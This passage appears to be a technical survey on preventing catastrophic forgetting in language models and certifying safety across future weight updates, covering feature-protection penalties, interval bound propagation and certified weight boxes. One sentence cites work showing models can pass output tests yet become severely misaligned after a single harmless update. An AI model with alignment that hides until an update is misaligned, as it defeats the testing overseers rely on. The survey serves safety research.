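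Safety can depend heavily on a few directions that other abilities also use, so Ponkshe and colleagues' findings are compatible with a low-rank sensitive subspace. Re-estimating those directions during training would keep the protection up to date, but the model would still need them just as much to learn the new task.

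## Does protecting features during training reduce forgetting in practice?

While a model learns a new task, a developer can penalise changes in its activations instead of restricting its weights. Three recent methods do this for components or features that researchers found with interpretability tools. All three usually reduce forgetting compared with unprotected training, sometimes by a large amount. How well they support a guarantee depends on whether anyone tested the protected features causally, which inputs the method measures activation changes on, and whether training can still change the later layers.

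Researchers have tried all three on TRACE, a benchmark that trains a language model on up to eight tasks in a fixed order. The tasks include judging the stance of Chinese social media posts, summarising meetings, completing Python code, answering science questions and simplifying German news.

### Function vectors

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, protect ten attention heads. When a prompt contains worked examples of a task, such as pairs of opposite words, certain heads carry information about which task the examples illustrate. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' typical outputs, and building it takes four steps:

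1. Run the model on prompts with ten worked examples of task $T$. Average each head's output at the end of the prompt, using only prompts that the model answers correctly. Call the average for head $k$ in layer $l$ $\bar h^T_{lk}$.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the model usually gets the final question wrong. Replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.
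3. Repeat this for every head on several tasks, and keep the set $S$ of ten heads with the largest average effect.
4. Add up the average outputs of those heads: $\theta_T = \sum_{(l,k)\in S} \bar h^T_{lk}$.

Adding a function vector to the original model's activations made the model much better at tasks such as finding opposites, even when the prompt contained no examples. Adding random vectors had almost no effect.

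Function vectors also helped restore performance after forgetting. When Jiang and colleagues added a benchmark's original function vector to fine-tuned models, scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose by an average of 7.3 points in one setting, using the best of the five layers they tried. They conclude that a fine-tuned model mostly still has its old abilities but activates the wrong one. This fits earlier evidence that features often stay readable after the output has failed.

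Their training method adds two penalties to the new task's loss:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha_1 \sum_{(l,k)\in S}\big\|h^{\text{old}}_{lk}(x) - h_{lk}(x)\big\|^2 + \alpha_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,P^{+\theta}_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is an input from the new task and "old" refers to the model just before training on that task. The $\alpha_1$ term keeps the ten heads' outputs close to their old values. The $\alpha_2$ term pulls the model's answers towards those the old model gives when the new task's function vector is added at one layer, which makes training more likely to use an ability the model already has.

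With Llama 2 7B on six of the TRACE tasks, the average scores were:

| Training | General tests, no examples | General tests, with examples | TRACE tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.9 | 54.4 | – |
| LoRA | 46.2 | 38.1 | 41.2 |
| LoRA with function-vector penalties | 53.1 | 54.3 | 53.3 |
| EWC | 49.1 | 48.0 | 54.2 |
| EWC with function-vector penalties | 51.3 | 54.0 | 45.5 |

LoRA training had destroyed much of the model's ability to learn from examples, and the penalties restored nearly all of what was lost. On the TRACE tasks, however, EWC alone scored slightly higher, and adding the penalties to EWC lowered the score by almost nine points. For Mistral 7B, adding the penalties to LoRA lowered the general score without examples by 1.5 points. The method is evidently better at preserving general abilities than at preserving recently learned tasks.

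### Matching stored SAE features

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SAE-FD*, use an SAE to compare a model's current activations with stored ones. They train the SAE once on the original model, then freeze it. After each task, they store the last layer's MLP outputs on 200 of that task's training examples. While the model learns later tasks, they repeatedly draw some stored examples, run the current model on them and pass the new and stored activations through the SAE.

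Let $f$ and $f^{\text{old}}$ be the feature values before the SAE sets negative ones to zero, and let $A$ be the set of features that were active in the stored activation. The penalty at each position in the text is

$$L_{\text{FD}} = 1 - \frac{f\cdot f^{\text{old}}}{\|f\|\,\|f^{\text{old}}\|} + \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{k\in A}\big(f_k - f^{\text{old}}_k\big)^2.$$

The cosine term penalises changes in the overall mix of features. It is unaffected if every value doubles, so the squared term penalises changes in magnitude, while leaving inactive features free for new tasks.

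The method adjusts the weight on this penalty during training so that the weighted penalty makes up about 15% of the total loss. If the new task's loss is 1.7 and the unweighted penalty is 0.1, the target weight is 3, because $3 \times 0.1 = 0.3$ is 15% of the total loss of 2.0. With a fixed weight of 1, the model forgot more on TRACE, with backward transfer of −2.38% compared with −0.46% for the full method.

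For LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Zhang and colleagues report these results on TRACE:

| Method | Average accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 42.36% | −5.97% |
| GORP, which restricts gradients to chosen subspaces | 50.40% | −0.70% |
| SAE feature distillation | 52.70% | −0.46% |

The ten-point lead over EWC probably overstates the benefit of using features. Zhang and colleagues took published figures for other methods where they could, and they warn that those experiments used different settings. The GORP experiments, for example, used only one pass through each task's data. Zhang and colleagues also report two accuracies for unprotected LoRA on this model, 34.30% and 38.21%, so differences in set-up alone may account for about four points.

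A more informative comparison replaces the SAE features with the raw activations and penalises their squared change. On Vicuna 7B, matching raw activations gave 51.31% accuracy and −0.96% backward transfer, against 53.50% and −0.69% with SAE features. On Mistral 7B, it gave 56.80% and −3.33%, against 57.13% and −1.47%. SAE features did better on both models, but most of the protection seems to come from matching stored activations, whether raw or encoded as SAE features. The paper also gives two different accuracy scores for the full method on Mistral, 57.13% and 57.80%, and the gap between them is larger than the 0.33-point gain from using SAE features.

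All the TRACE results come from a single task order. On an easier benchmark of four text-classification tasks, Zhang and colleagues tried three orders, and accuracy stayed between 87.90% and 88.55%.

### A drift budget and a plasticity floor

Ning and colleagues start from an explicit statement of what training should do. Each feature $i$ gets a score $m_i$ between 0 and 1 for how much the new task uses it. The score is the feature's average activation on the new task's data, rescaled and then raised if features with similar decoder directions are also active. A second score, $p_i$, says how strongly to preserve the feature. With $d_i$ for the feature's average drift, they want to minimise the new task's loss subject to

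$$d_i \le \varepsilon_s \;\text{ for every feature to be preserved}, \qquad d_i \ge \varepsilon_p\, m_i \;\text{ for every feature}.$$

The limit $\varepsilon_s$ is the most drift allowed. The floor $\varepsilon_p$ is the least that the features used by the new task must move, which rules out the trivial solution of learning nothing.

To turn these constraints into a loss, Ning and colleagues give each one a multiplier $\mu \ge 0$, a price for breaking it. A fixed price would penalise drift even within the budget, and training the prices alongside the weights is often unstable. They therefore charge a cost of $a\mu^2$ for raising the price, which gives the best price a simple formula:

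$$\max_{\mu\ge0}\big[\mu(d_i - \varepsilon_s) - a\mu^2\big] = \frac{\max(0,\,d_i-\varepsilon_s)^2}{4a}.$$

Doing the same for the floor gives the full loss for a dictionary of $F$ features:

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \frac{\beta}{F}\sum_i p_i\max(0,\,d_i-\varepsilon_s)^2 + \frac{\alpha}{F}\sum_i\max(0,\,\varepsilon_p m_i - d_i)^2.$$

EWC is a special case that uses weights instead of features and Fisher values as the scores $p_i$, with a budget of zero and no floor.

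The data-free variant sets $p_i = 1 - m_i$, so it preserves the features that the new task uses least. The replay variant sets every $p_i$ to 1 and applies the limits separately at each position in the stored text. Ning and colleagues tested both on TRACE and on MedCL, a sequence of ten biomedical tasks, and ran the main comparisons with three random seeds. Each cell gives the average final score, followed by backward transfer:

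| Method | TRACE, Gemma 2 9B | TRACE, Llama 3.1 8B | MedCL, Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 0.379 / −0.185 | 0.556 / −0.051 | 0.482 / −0.185 |
| EWC | 0.524 / −0.060 | 0.564 / −0.014 | 0.477 / −0.176 |
| Data-free variant | 0.539 / −0.041 | 0.575 / −0.045 | 0.501 / −0.134 |
| SAE feature distillation | 0.565 / −0.025 | 0.597 / −0.009 | 0.519 / −0.105 |
| Replay variant | 0.559 / −0.012 | 0.601 / −0.011 | 0.620 / −0.042 |
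| O-LoRA, which adds new matrices for each task | 0.627 / −0.021 | 0.602 / −0.027 | 0.509 / −0.067 |

The data-free variant had a higher final score than EWC each time, but on TRACE with Gemma the difference was within one standard deviation. On Llama, EWC forgot less than the data-free variant but also learned less. EWC trailed feature distillation by three or four points on TRACE here, compared with ten in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The two comparisons used different models, and Ning and colleagues also ran EWC themselves and tuned the strength of its penalty.

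About 85% of the replay variant's ten-point lead over feature distillation on MedCL comes from two of the ten tasks, both of which involve checking health or scientific claims.

In a single-seed test on TRACE with Gemma, the score was 0.351 with neither penalty, 0.480 with only the drift budget, 0.385 with only the floor and 0.538 with both. The floor forces some features to move, yet adding it to the budget also improved retention of old tasks. Ning and colleagues normally set the budget at the 90th percentile of the drift seen in unprotected training. When they lowered it to the 80th percentile, training became unstable and the score fell to 0.420. The smallest possible drift would help a proof, but training may not work under so strict a limit.

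### Are features more selective than weights?

Ning and colleagues argue that their method works because features separate tasks better than weights do. To test this, they took pairs of tasks, such as Python completion and German simplification, and selected the 5% of SAE features most active on each. They trained a linear classifier to predict which task a feature came from, using its decoder direction. They did the same for the 5% of neurons with the highest Fisher importance, using the direction in which each neuron writes to the activations.

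The classifier's score is the probability that it ranks a random item from one task above a random item from the other, so guessing scores 0.50. With SAE features it scored 0.88 on TRACE and 0.87 on MedCL, and with neurons it scored 0.50 on both. In a related measurement, the directions of one task's important neurons overlapped with another task's features 91–96% as much as with the first task's own features. For the first task's top features, the figure was 43–61%.

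These results make it plausible that a penalty on features interferes less with new learning than a penalty on weights. But the researchers chose features by how active they were and neurons by how much they affected the loss, so the comparison changes both what is protected and how it is chosen. Features that fire on Python code would also be easy to tell from features that fire on German news even if the model needed neither for its answers. And selectivity can't explain the success of the replay variant, which preserves every feature on its stored inputs.

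### What the three methods protect

| Method | How researchers chose what to protect | Inputs for measuring drift | Can later layers change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function-vector training | Ten heads with the largest causal effects | New task only | Yes |
| SAE feature distillation | Features active on stored inputs, plus the overall direction | 200 stored examples per old task | Only fixed weights follow, but other signals bypass the measured output |
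| SAE-guided, replay | Every feature | 200 stored examples per old task | Yes |
| SAE-guided, data-free | Features the new task uses least | New task only | Yes |

Only function-vector training starts from a causal finding, and it doesn't measure drift on any of the inputs where it aims to preserve behaviour. The function vectors for the general benchmarks also stayed fairly stable during training. However, the causal finding becomes less accurate as the model trains. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their search on Llama 2 as it learned five text-generation tasks without the penalties, a few new heads entered the top ten. The change was slow, and they kept using the original ten.

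Zhang and colleagues come closest to keeping the later layers fixed. They measure features at the output of the last MLP and train only attention weights, so the weights after that point don't change. But a transformer adds each layer's output to a running total and computes its final scores from that total. Training can therefore alter what the attention layers contribute while the last MLP's output stays the same. Over the eight tasks, the share of variance that the SAE failed to explain on Vicuna also rose from 5.4% to 9.7%, so the error term was growing.

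The replay variant limits drift on old inputs at one layer of Gemma, and training can change all of the roughly ten layers after it. The replay variant forgot less than the data-free variant in all three settings. This agrees with the earlier evidence that drift on old inputs matters more than drift on new ones, though the two variants also differ in which features they preserve.

### Circuits under two kinds of training

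If preserving a circuit preserves behaviour, training methods that forget less should leave circuits more intact. Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues looked for this pattern in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (ICML 2026), without protecting any part of the model during training. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, to teach Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer science questions. They then continued training with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when its own answers are right.

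To find a circuit, the researchers patched attention heads' outputs from the model's run on an altered chemistry question, such as one with the answer options swapped, into its run on the original question. They searched for a small set of heads that made the model give the answer to the altered question. In the original model, this circuit contained 297 heads, or 51.6% of the total. The circuit after supervised fine-tuning included about 52% of those 297 heads, and the circuit after reinforcement learning included about 68%.

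Random sets of heads as large as these circuits would include about 46% and 51% of the original heads, so the real overlaps exceed chance by about 6 and 17 percentage points, with the larger excess for reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning also forgot less, even though its outputs had a higher KL divergence from the original model's. Overlap between circuits therefore matched forgetting better than distance between outputs did.

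But the evidence for a causal link is weak. The circuits were for chemistry questions, part of the subject the model was learning, but Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured forgetting on abilities such as common sense, factual accuracy and following instructions. Two searches of the same unchanged model might return different circuits, because many circuits can pass the same test. A head's importance in the original model hardly predicted how much its role changed (a correlation of −0.13 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.02 for reinforcement learning). The study covers only the attention heads of one model. The conference abstract of *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* suggests training with penalties that protect circuits directly, which would be a better test of whether preserving them helps.

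### The missing control

Researchers could test whether it matters that the protected heads are causally important by training otherwise identical models while protecting ten causally important heads, ten random heads, or ten heads that are just as active but have no measurable effect. They would have to compare models that learned the new task equally well, because a penalty can reduce forgetting by slowing learning. No published study of feature protection appears to include such a control.

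Jiang and colleagues used random vectors only to steer the original model. This control shows that the function vector has a specific effect, but not that protecting it during training does. Testing that would require a control that protects random vectors during training. There is good reason to run one, since random directions often did about as well as supposedly safety-related ones in Ponkshe and colleagues' tests.

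Another of their comparisons comes closer to testing whether the choice of heads matters. They mixed each fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original model, a method that singles out no heads. With LoRA on Llama 2, this achieved 55–65% of the improvement that function-vector training made on general tests with examples. It also kept the function vectors more stable. Their stability may therefore result partly from a smaller change to the whole model, and much of the benefit seems available without knowing which heads matter. The remaining 35–45% could reflect the choice of heads, the KL penalty or both, because the function-vector training in this comparison always used the two penalties together.

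### From lower forgetting to a bound

The drift budget in Ning and colleagues' method is a target that training can exceed. Suppose that letting one fully preserved feature drift further lowers the new task's loss by 0.001 per unit of drift. Training then gains from extra drift until the penalty grows equally fast, which happens at

$$d_i - \varepsilon_s = \frac{0.001\,F}{2\beta} = \frac{0.001 \times 16{,}384}{2 \times 6.5} \approx 1.26,$$

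using their settings for Gemma. The feature ends up 1.26 above its budget, however small the budget is. In the replay variant, a cap also prevents the penalty from contributing more than half as much as the new task's loss. Zhang and colleagues' adjustable weight fell from 10 to 0.2 while their model learned the second TRACE task, so the protection weakened 50-fold during a single stage of training. These choices make sense for balancing old and new tasks, but they leave no fixed limit on drift that a proof could use. Even a hard limit would leave changes in later layers or in the reconstruction error uncontrolled.

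Averages also hide losses that a guarantee would have to cover. Zhang and colleagues' backward transfer was −0.46%, but accuracy on science questions fell by 3.6 points while accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems rose by 2.4. Scores at the end of a sequence can also miss temporary failures. In one run of the replay variant, the score for summarising meetings dropped from 0.649 to 0.439 when the model learned arithmetic, then recovered to 0.630 two tasks later, after training on German simplification. Backward transfer shows only a small loss here, but anyone using the model before it recovered would have got much worse summaries.

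A developer can still certify the accuracy of a model trained in any of these ways by testing it after training. Zhang and colleagues' LLaMA-2 model answered 78.8% of 500 science questions correctly after the last task. If the test set meets the usual conditions, that score certifies an accuracy of at least 73.3% with 95% confidence. The calculation uses only the test answers, so the same score would certify the same accuracy if the researchers had protected random features or none.

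## Which guarantees about future updates exist, and do they use interpretability?

Testing a model after training certifies only its current weights. A guarantee about the next update has to cover weights that don't exist yet, and the current model's outputs are a poor guide to them. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, an ICML paper, shows that language models can pass standard tests of their outputs and then become severely misaligned after a single harmless update. The existing guarantees about future updates therefore work with the weights directly.

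### Proving that a box of weights is safe

A locally invariant domain is a connected region of weight settings that contains the model's current weights and in which every setting meets the required standard of behaviour. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use the term for regions where every setting is safe, which they define as having an average penalty of at most $\delta$. In practice the region is usually a box, which gives each weight a minimum and maximum value.

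Interval bound propagation (IBP) covers every setting in a box in one calculation, which testing cannot do because there are infinitely many settings. It replaces each number in the network with a lower and an upper limit, then passes these limits forward layer by layer.

Take a network with one input $x$ and two adjustable weights, which computes a hidden value and two scores:

$$h = \max(0,\, w_1 x), \qquad s_{\text{right}} = w_2 h, \qquad s_{\text{wrong}} = h.$$

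With $x = 1$, $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$, the scores are 2 and 1, so the network gives the right answer. Now let each weight move by up to 0.2:

| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| $h$ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| $w_2$ | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Score of right answer | 0.8 × 1.8 = 1.44 | 1.2 × 2.2 = 2.64 |
| Score of wrong answer | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The lowest possible score for the right answer, 1.44, is above the highest possible score for the wrong one, 1.2, so the network answers correctly at every setting in the box.

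IBP never overestimates the smallest lead, but it often underestimates it. Here it guarantees a lead of only 0.24, because it combines a score of 1.44, which requires $h = 0.8$, with a score of 1.2, which requires $h = 1.2$, and $h$ cannot have both values at once. The smallest lead that any setting in the box gives is 0.64. In this example IBP can certify boxes that let each weight move by up to about 0.27, although any movement below 1 would be safe.

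IBP counts an example as correct only if the right answer scores highest in this worst case. The share of examples that pass is a certified lower limit on accuracy for those examples at every setting in the box. Using a separate worst setting for each example makes this limit somewhat more pessimistic. Suppose the network misclassifies one of two images only when some weight is above 0.5, and the other only when the same weight is below −0.5. No setting gets both wrong, so the true worst accuracy is 50%, but the certified accuracy is 0% for a box that includes values from both ranges.

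### Training inside the box

Once a developer has a certified box, any training method can use it. Whenever training proposes a value $\theta'_i$ for a weight, the developer moves it to the nearest permitted value:

$$\Pi(\theta')_i = \min\big(\max(\theta'_i,\, l_i),\, u_i\big),$$

where $l_i$ and $u_i$ are the limits for that weight. This is a projection onto the box. It keeps the guarantee for a simple reason: the bound covers every setting in the box, and the projected weights are in the box. The proof assumes nothing about the new data, the loss or the number of steps. It also doesn't rely on an approximation around the old weights, which is where protecting a fixed set of sensitive directions can fail.

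In the two-weight network, suppose training on task B would change the weights to $w_1 = 1.5$ and $w_2 = 0.7$. The right answer would then score 1.05 and the wrong one 1.5, so the network would get task A's example wrong. Projection changes the weights to 1.2 and 1.8, which gives scores of 2.16 and 1.2. A developer can project just once, at the end of training, but projecting after every step lets the other weights compensate when one reaches its limit.

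To protect several tasks, the developer computes a box for each and keeps the weights in their intersection. Suppose the box for task B, computed around the new weights, allows $w_1$ from 1.0 to 1.4 and $w_2$ from 1.7 to 1.9. Together with A's box, this leaves 1.0 to 1.2 for $w_1$ and 1.8 to 1.9 for $w_2$. Every setting in this smaller box is safe for both tasks. The current weights always lie in the intersection, provided the model already met the standard for B. But the intersection can shrink until the model has little room to learn.

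Boxes are easy to intersect, which avoids the computational difficulty that Knoblauch and colleagues identified for irregular sets of acceptable weights. But a box leaves out many good weight settings, and a later task may need one of them.

### From InterContiNet to the largest safe box

Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, introduced an early method of this kind, InterContiNet. It describes each weight by a centre and a radius. For a new task, training first moves the centres within the previous box. It then fixes the centres, starts with the widest radii that still fit in the previous box, and shrinks them until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen fraction of the network's training accuracy. Each task's box lies inside the one before, so the worst case for an old task can't get any worse. (One inequality in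 the paper's theorem on this point runs the wrong way, but the guarantee needs only the correct direction.)

They tested the method on Split-MNIST, which divides images of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. The table gives the average accuracy across all five tasks at the end of training. In the easiest version, the network is given the task each image comes from, while in the hardest it has to choose among all ten digits.

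| Method | Task known | Two shared labels | All ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 97.0% | 76.9% | 18.9% |
| Learning without Forgetting, which keeps answers close to the old model's | 97.0% | 82.8% | 49.4% |
| InterContiNet | 98.9% | 77.8% | 40.7% |
| Training on all the data together | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.5% |

InterContiNet did at least as well as EWC in all three versions and also provided a guarantee. On small colour photographs with the task known, however, it scored 73%, while Learning without Forgetting scored 93%.

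The guaranteed accuracy could be far below the measured accuracy. In an experiment on images of clothing, the network scored 95.3% on the first task. With the fraction set at 0.95, the method guaranteed that accuracy on that task would never fall below about 90.5%. With the fraction at 0.05, it guaranteed less than 5%, yet measured accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% throughout the sequence. Some of this gap arises because IBP's bounds are conservative, and some because training on a new task doesn't search for the worst point in the box. A developer can't rely on accuracy above the guarantee, which Wołczyk and colleagues warn might disappear with further training.

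InterContiNet looks for any valid box, while *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, first posted in December 2025) looks for the largest one, because a larger box can only improve the best possible result on the next task. Its algorithm enlarges the box step by step while adjusting a penalty for breaking the safety limit. Because accuracy changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, the search uses the probability of the right answer instead. A separate IBP calculation then checks the true accuracy of the finished box. This check means that a bad search can't produce a false certificate, though it can produce a small or badly shaped box.

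In one run of 1,000 steps, the box kept growing, but the versions that allowed the best learning on the next task appeared early. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that the later growth was mostly in weights that hardly affect the output. They therefore save several boxes during the search, and later project onto either the nearest one or the one that gives the lowest loss on the new task.

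### What the experiments certified

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested their method on Split-MNIST over 100 runs, using a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer. When the network had to distinguish all the digits seen so far, its accuracy was competitive with that of EWC and similar methods. When it only classified digits as odd or even, average accuracy was again similar, and the network retained more accuracy on the first task. The paper plots the certified accuracies but doesn't tabulate them.

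The paper's experiment on the small photographs of Split-CIFAR-10 used a standard image classifier, ResNet-18, that was trained on the first task and then had only its last linear layer fine-tuned. The appendix instead describes a small multilayer classifier on top of the ResNet, but in both versions the ResNet's earlier layers stay fixed after the first task. When each task was to distinguish animals from other things, the method was consistently more accurate than its competitors, but its certified accuracy was lower than the accuracy those competitors achieved without a guarantee.

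Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran two experiments with language models. In the first, they used five models to turn text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent its content. They trained a linear layer on these embeddings to detect hate speech in the Jigsaw dataset, computed a certified box for that layer, and then updated the layer on each of five other datasets. In the second, they started from a classifier of English reviews as negative, neutral or positive and updated it on reviews in other languages. In both experiments, they report certified limits on the original task that are conservative but far from trivial, and accuracy on the new tasks similar to EWC's. However, each EWC baseline used only one embedding model, so many of these comparisons also reflect differences between embeddings.

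These results are the closest to present-day language models, but the language models' weights stayed fixed. With fixed embeddings, no feature can drift on an old input, so only $R$, the change in later layers, remains in the earlier four-term inequality, and the box limits it. A single linear layer is also the best case for IBP, because the bound on each example is then exact. The guarantee therefore covers a classifier attached to a language model, but does not cover how the text the model generates would change if its weights did.

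### How many held-out examples?

IBP certifies accuracy on a list of examples. To extend the result to new inputs from the same distribution, the developer has to subtract a margin for sampling error, which Hoeffding's inequality gives. With 200 held-out examples, each scored 0 or 1, and a 5% chance that the bound fails, the margin is about 8.7 percentage points. If 95% of the 200 examples pass the worst-case test, the certified accuracy on new inputs is about 86.3%. A sample of 200 is realistic, since in one version of their method Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues recompute the box from 200 stored examples of each earlier task when the model can't learn enough inside the old box.

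A developer can often certify a higher accuracy with the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is designed for counts of successes and failures. If all 200 examples pass, Clopper–Pearson certifies an accuracy of at least 98.5%, compared with 91.3% from Hoeffding. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson to certify how often a filter misses attacks.

The hate-speech experiment required a minimum balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, so a rare class needs its own allowance. If only 20 of the 200 examples are hate speech, Hoeffding's allowance for that class is 27 percentage points.

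These calculations all assume that the developer chose the box before looking at the examples. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the correction in terms of held-out data, but the algorithm in their appendix fits each box on the same examples that trained the model, and they describe no separate set for certification. The resulting certificate is still valid for those examples but not for the distribution, because the search may have enlarged the box in ways that are safe only for that sample.

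*Human-Centered Learning Mechanics* (2026) makes the same point about a different method, where choosing a model after seeing the test examples invalidates the proof unless a further bound covers every choice that could have been made. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* avoids this problem by using separate data for generating candidates and for certifying them. A developer with a finished box could likewise run IBP once on fresh examples. This would take fairly little compute, at most that of four ordinary runs of the network per example.

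Saving several boxes increases the allowance, because later training may use any of them, so all the certificates must hold at the same time. In the Split-MNIST experiments, the search ran for 200 steps and saved a box every 20. With ten boxes and 200 fresh examples, the allowance rises from 8.7 to 11.5 percentage points. Recomputing a box partway through a sequence also requires either fresh examples or a similar allowance for reusing the old ones.

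### SafeAdapt

Sampling error disappears if the developer can list every situation that matters. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) does this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn rewards. It uses the same kind of box as *Provably Safe Model Updates*, which appeared four months earlier.

The developer supplies a rule that labels an action as unsafe if it could lead straight to a forbidden state, such as a hole in the ice. The method lists every state that has at least one unsafe action, then looks for the largest box of weights in which the agent's preferred action is safe in every listed state. IBP can't easily optimise a preferred action, so the method bounds the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has $M$ safe actions and their total probability exceeds $M/(M+1)$, the preferred action must be safe. With two safe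 actions, for instance, a total above 2/3 means at least one of them has a probability above 1/3, while all the unsafe actions together have less than 1/3.

The theorem needs four assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Every state has at least one safe action.
- The original agent already meets the probability threshold.
- The agent always takes its preferred action when deployed, instead of sampling from its probabilities.

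Under these assumptions, the agent never takes an unsafe action in the old task, however long it trains on the new one.

Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on two small grid worlds, with ten random seeds each. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross the ice without falling into a hole, and the new task moves the holes. In Poisoned Apple, it has to collect good apples and avoid bad ones. The table shows how the agents did on the old task after learning the new one:

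| World and training | Dangerous states with a safe action chosen | Episodes without an unsafe action | Reward (before → after) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, unprotected | 88% | 10% | 1.00 → 0.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 1.00 → 0.30 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.00 → 0.90 |
| Poisoned Apple, unprotected | 93% | 100% | 1.96 → 0.91 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.96 → 1.02 |
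| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 1.96 → 0.91 |

With EWC, the agent remained safe in 94% of the dangerous states in Frozen Lake but still took an unsafe action in 40% of episodes. This can happen if the agent's route passes through the few remaining states. With SafeAdapt, the agent remained safe in every dangerous state, and here the certified and measured figures agree.

Such a guarantee can be narrow. On Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt preserved safety completely, but the agent lost more than half of its reward on the old task, exactly as it did without protection. The theorem covers only the labelled actions, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will still collect apples well. The guarantee can also slow new learning. On an 8-by-8 version of Frozen Lake, agents trained with SafeAdapt succeeded at the new task 88% of the time, compared with 100% for the other methods.

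### Guarantees without projection

Instead of restricting the weights, a developer could also try to work out where training might take them. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses regions that contain every model a training procedure could produce if someone replaced up to $k$ of its $n$ training examples. When $k = n$, the region contains every model the procedure could produce from any dataset of $n$ examples. If an old behaviour held throughout that region, the developer could train on any such dataset without losing the behaviour. But the region must also include models trained on entirely adversarial data, so it will probably be too large for most behaviours to hold throughout it.

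Some properties need no region because the architecture enforces them. *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers* (2026) proves that one type of layer remains monotone, meaning its response keeps the same direction, whatever the data, the loss or the optimiser. This is the strongest kind of advance guarantee because it needs no checking and training can't break it. It is available only for properties that someone knows how to build in, and nobody has an architecture that guarantees a model will refuse dangerous requests for every setting of its weights.

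### Importance scores as guidance

None of InterContiNet, *Provably Safe Model Updates* and SafeAdapt uses a causal finding about a feature or a circuit. The method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues could naturally use one, because it can take importance scores to decide which weights may change. It fixes the other weights and searches for a large box, meaning a range of allowed values for each weight that may change.

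A wrong score cannot make the guarantee false. In the two-weight network, fixing $w_1$ allows IBP to certify almost any movement of $w_2$ below 1, while fixing $w_2$ allows it to certify a movement of only about 0.33 in $w_1$. Both boxes are safe because IBP checks each one without using the scores. If the new task needs $w_2$ to change and the score fixes $w_2$, the network cannot learn the task, but it keeps its old behaviour.

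Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tried two scores: Fisher information and synaptic intelligence, which estimates how much each weight contributed to lowering the loss during training. They trained on two Split-MNIST tasks in a row, with 15 random seeds, and measured accuracy on the second:

| Source of the scores | Weights fixed | Second-task accuracy, Fisher | Second-task accuracy, synaptic intelligence |
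|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | None | 20% | 20% |
| Old task | 5% | 39% | 39% |
| Sample of the new task | 82.5% | 73% | 73% |
| Sample of the new task | 95% | 5% | 7% |

The choice of task mattered a great deal, but the choice between the two scores made little difference. Knowing which weights the new task needed seems to have helped much more than knowing which ones the old task used, although results varied widely between seeds, with standard deviations of 12 to 25 percentage points. This is a reason to be cautious about mechanistic scores, because a causal finding about an old behaviour provides the less useful kind of information.

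Current methods for finding safety-related weights also select different weights when given different harmful prompts. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, applied four such methods, one of them in two versions, to several language models, using ten sets of harmful prompts for each. They measured agreement as the number of weights or neurons selected with all ten sets divided by the number selected with at least one. Agreement ranged from 0.28 to 0.72 for both versions of the method that scores individual weights and for one that scores neurons. For a method based on LoRA weights, it was 0.39 on one model and 0.01 on another. They couldn't reproduce the published results for the fourth method, which selects whole layers.

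This measure is demanding. If ten selections shared 90% of their members and each had a different remaining 10%, agreement would be only 0.47, so a mid-range score can still reflect substantial overlap. But when Li and colleagues excluded weights that also mattered for harmless requests, agreement fell to between 0.14 and 0.37 for the methods that score individual weights or neurons. A guarantee that depended on identifying "the safety weights" would therefore be unreliable. With a certified box, the same disagreement would affect only how much the model could learn.

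IBP could also be used to guarantee in advance that a feature found through interpretability will be preserved. It computes limits for every activation before the output, so it could bound how far the feature's value can drift at any setting in the box. To guarantee the behaviour, though, the developer would still have to pass those limits through the later layers, and the resulting output bound would hold whether or not anyone had identified the feature.

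### What keeps the guarantees small

Interval bounds get looser as networks become deeper and wider. For example, if a neuron receives 4,096 activations, each of size 1, and every incoming weight can move by $r$, the neuron's total input can change by up to $4{,}096\,r$. Keeping that change below 1 requires $r$ to be less than about 0.00024. Independent random weight changes of the same size would typically alter the input by only $64\,r$. The bound for the next layer must then cover the full range of all its inputs at once. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge that in a deep enough network the early layers may be effectively frozen, leaving only the last few able to learn.

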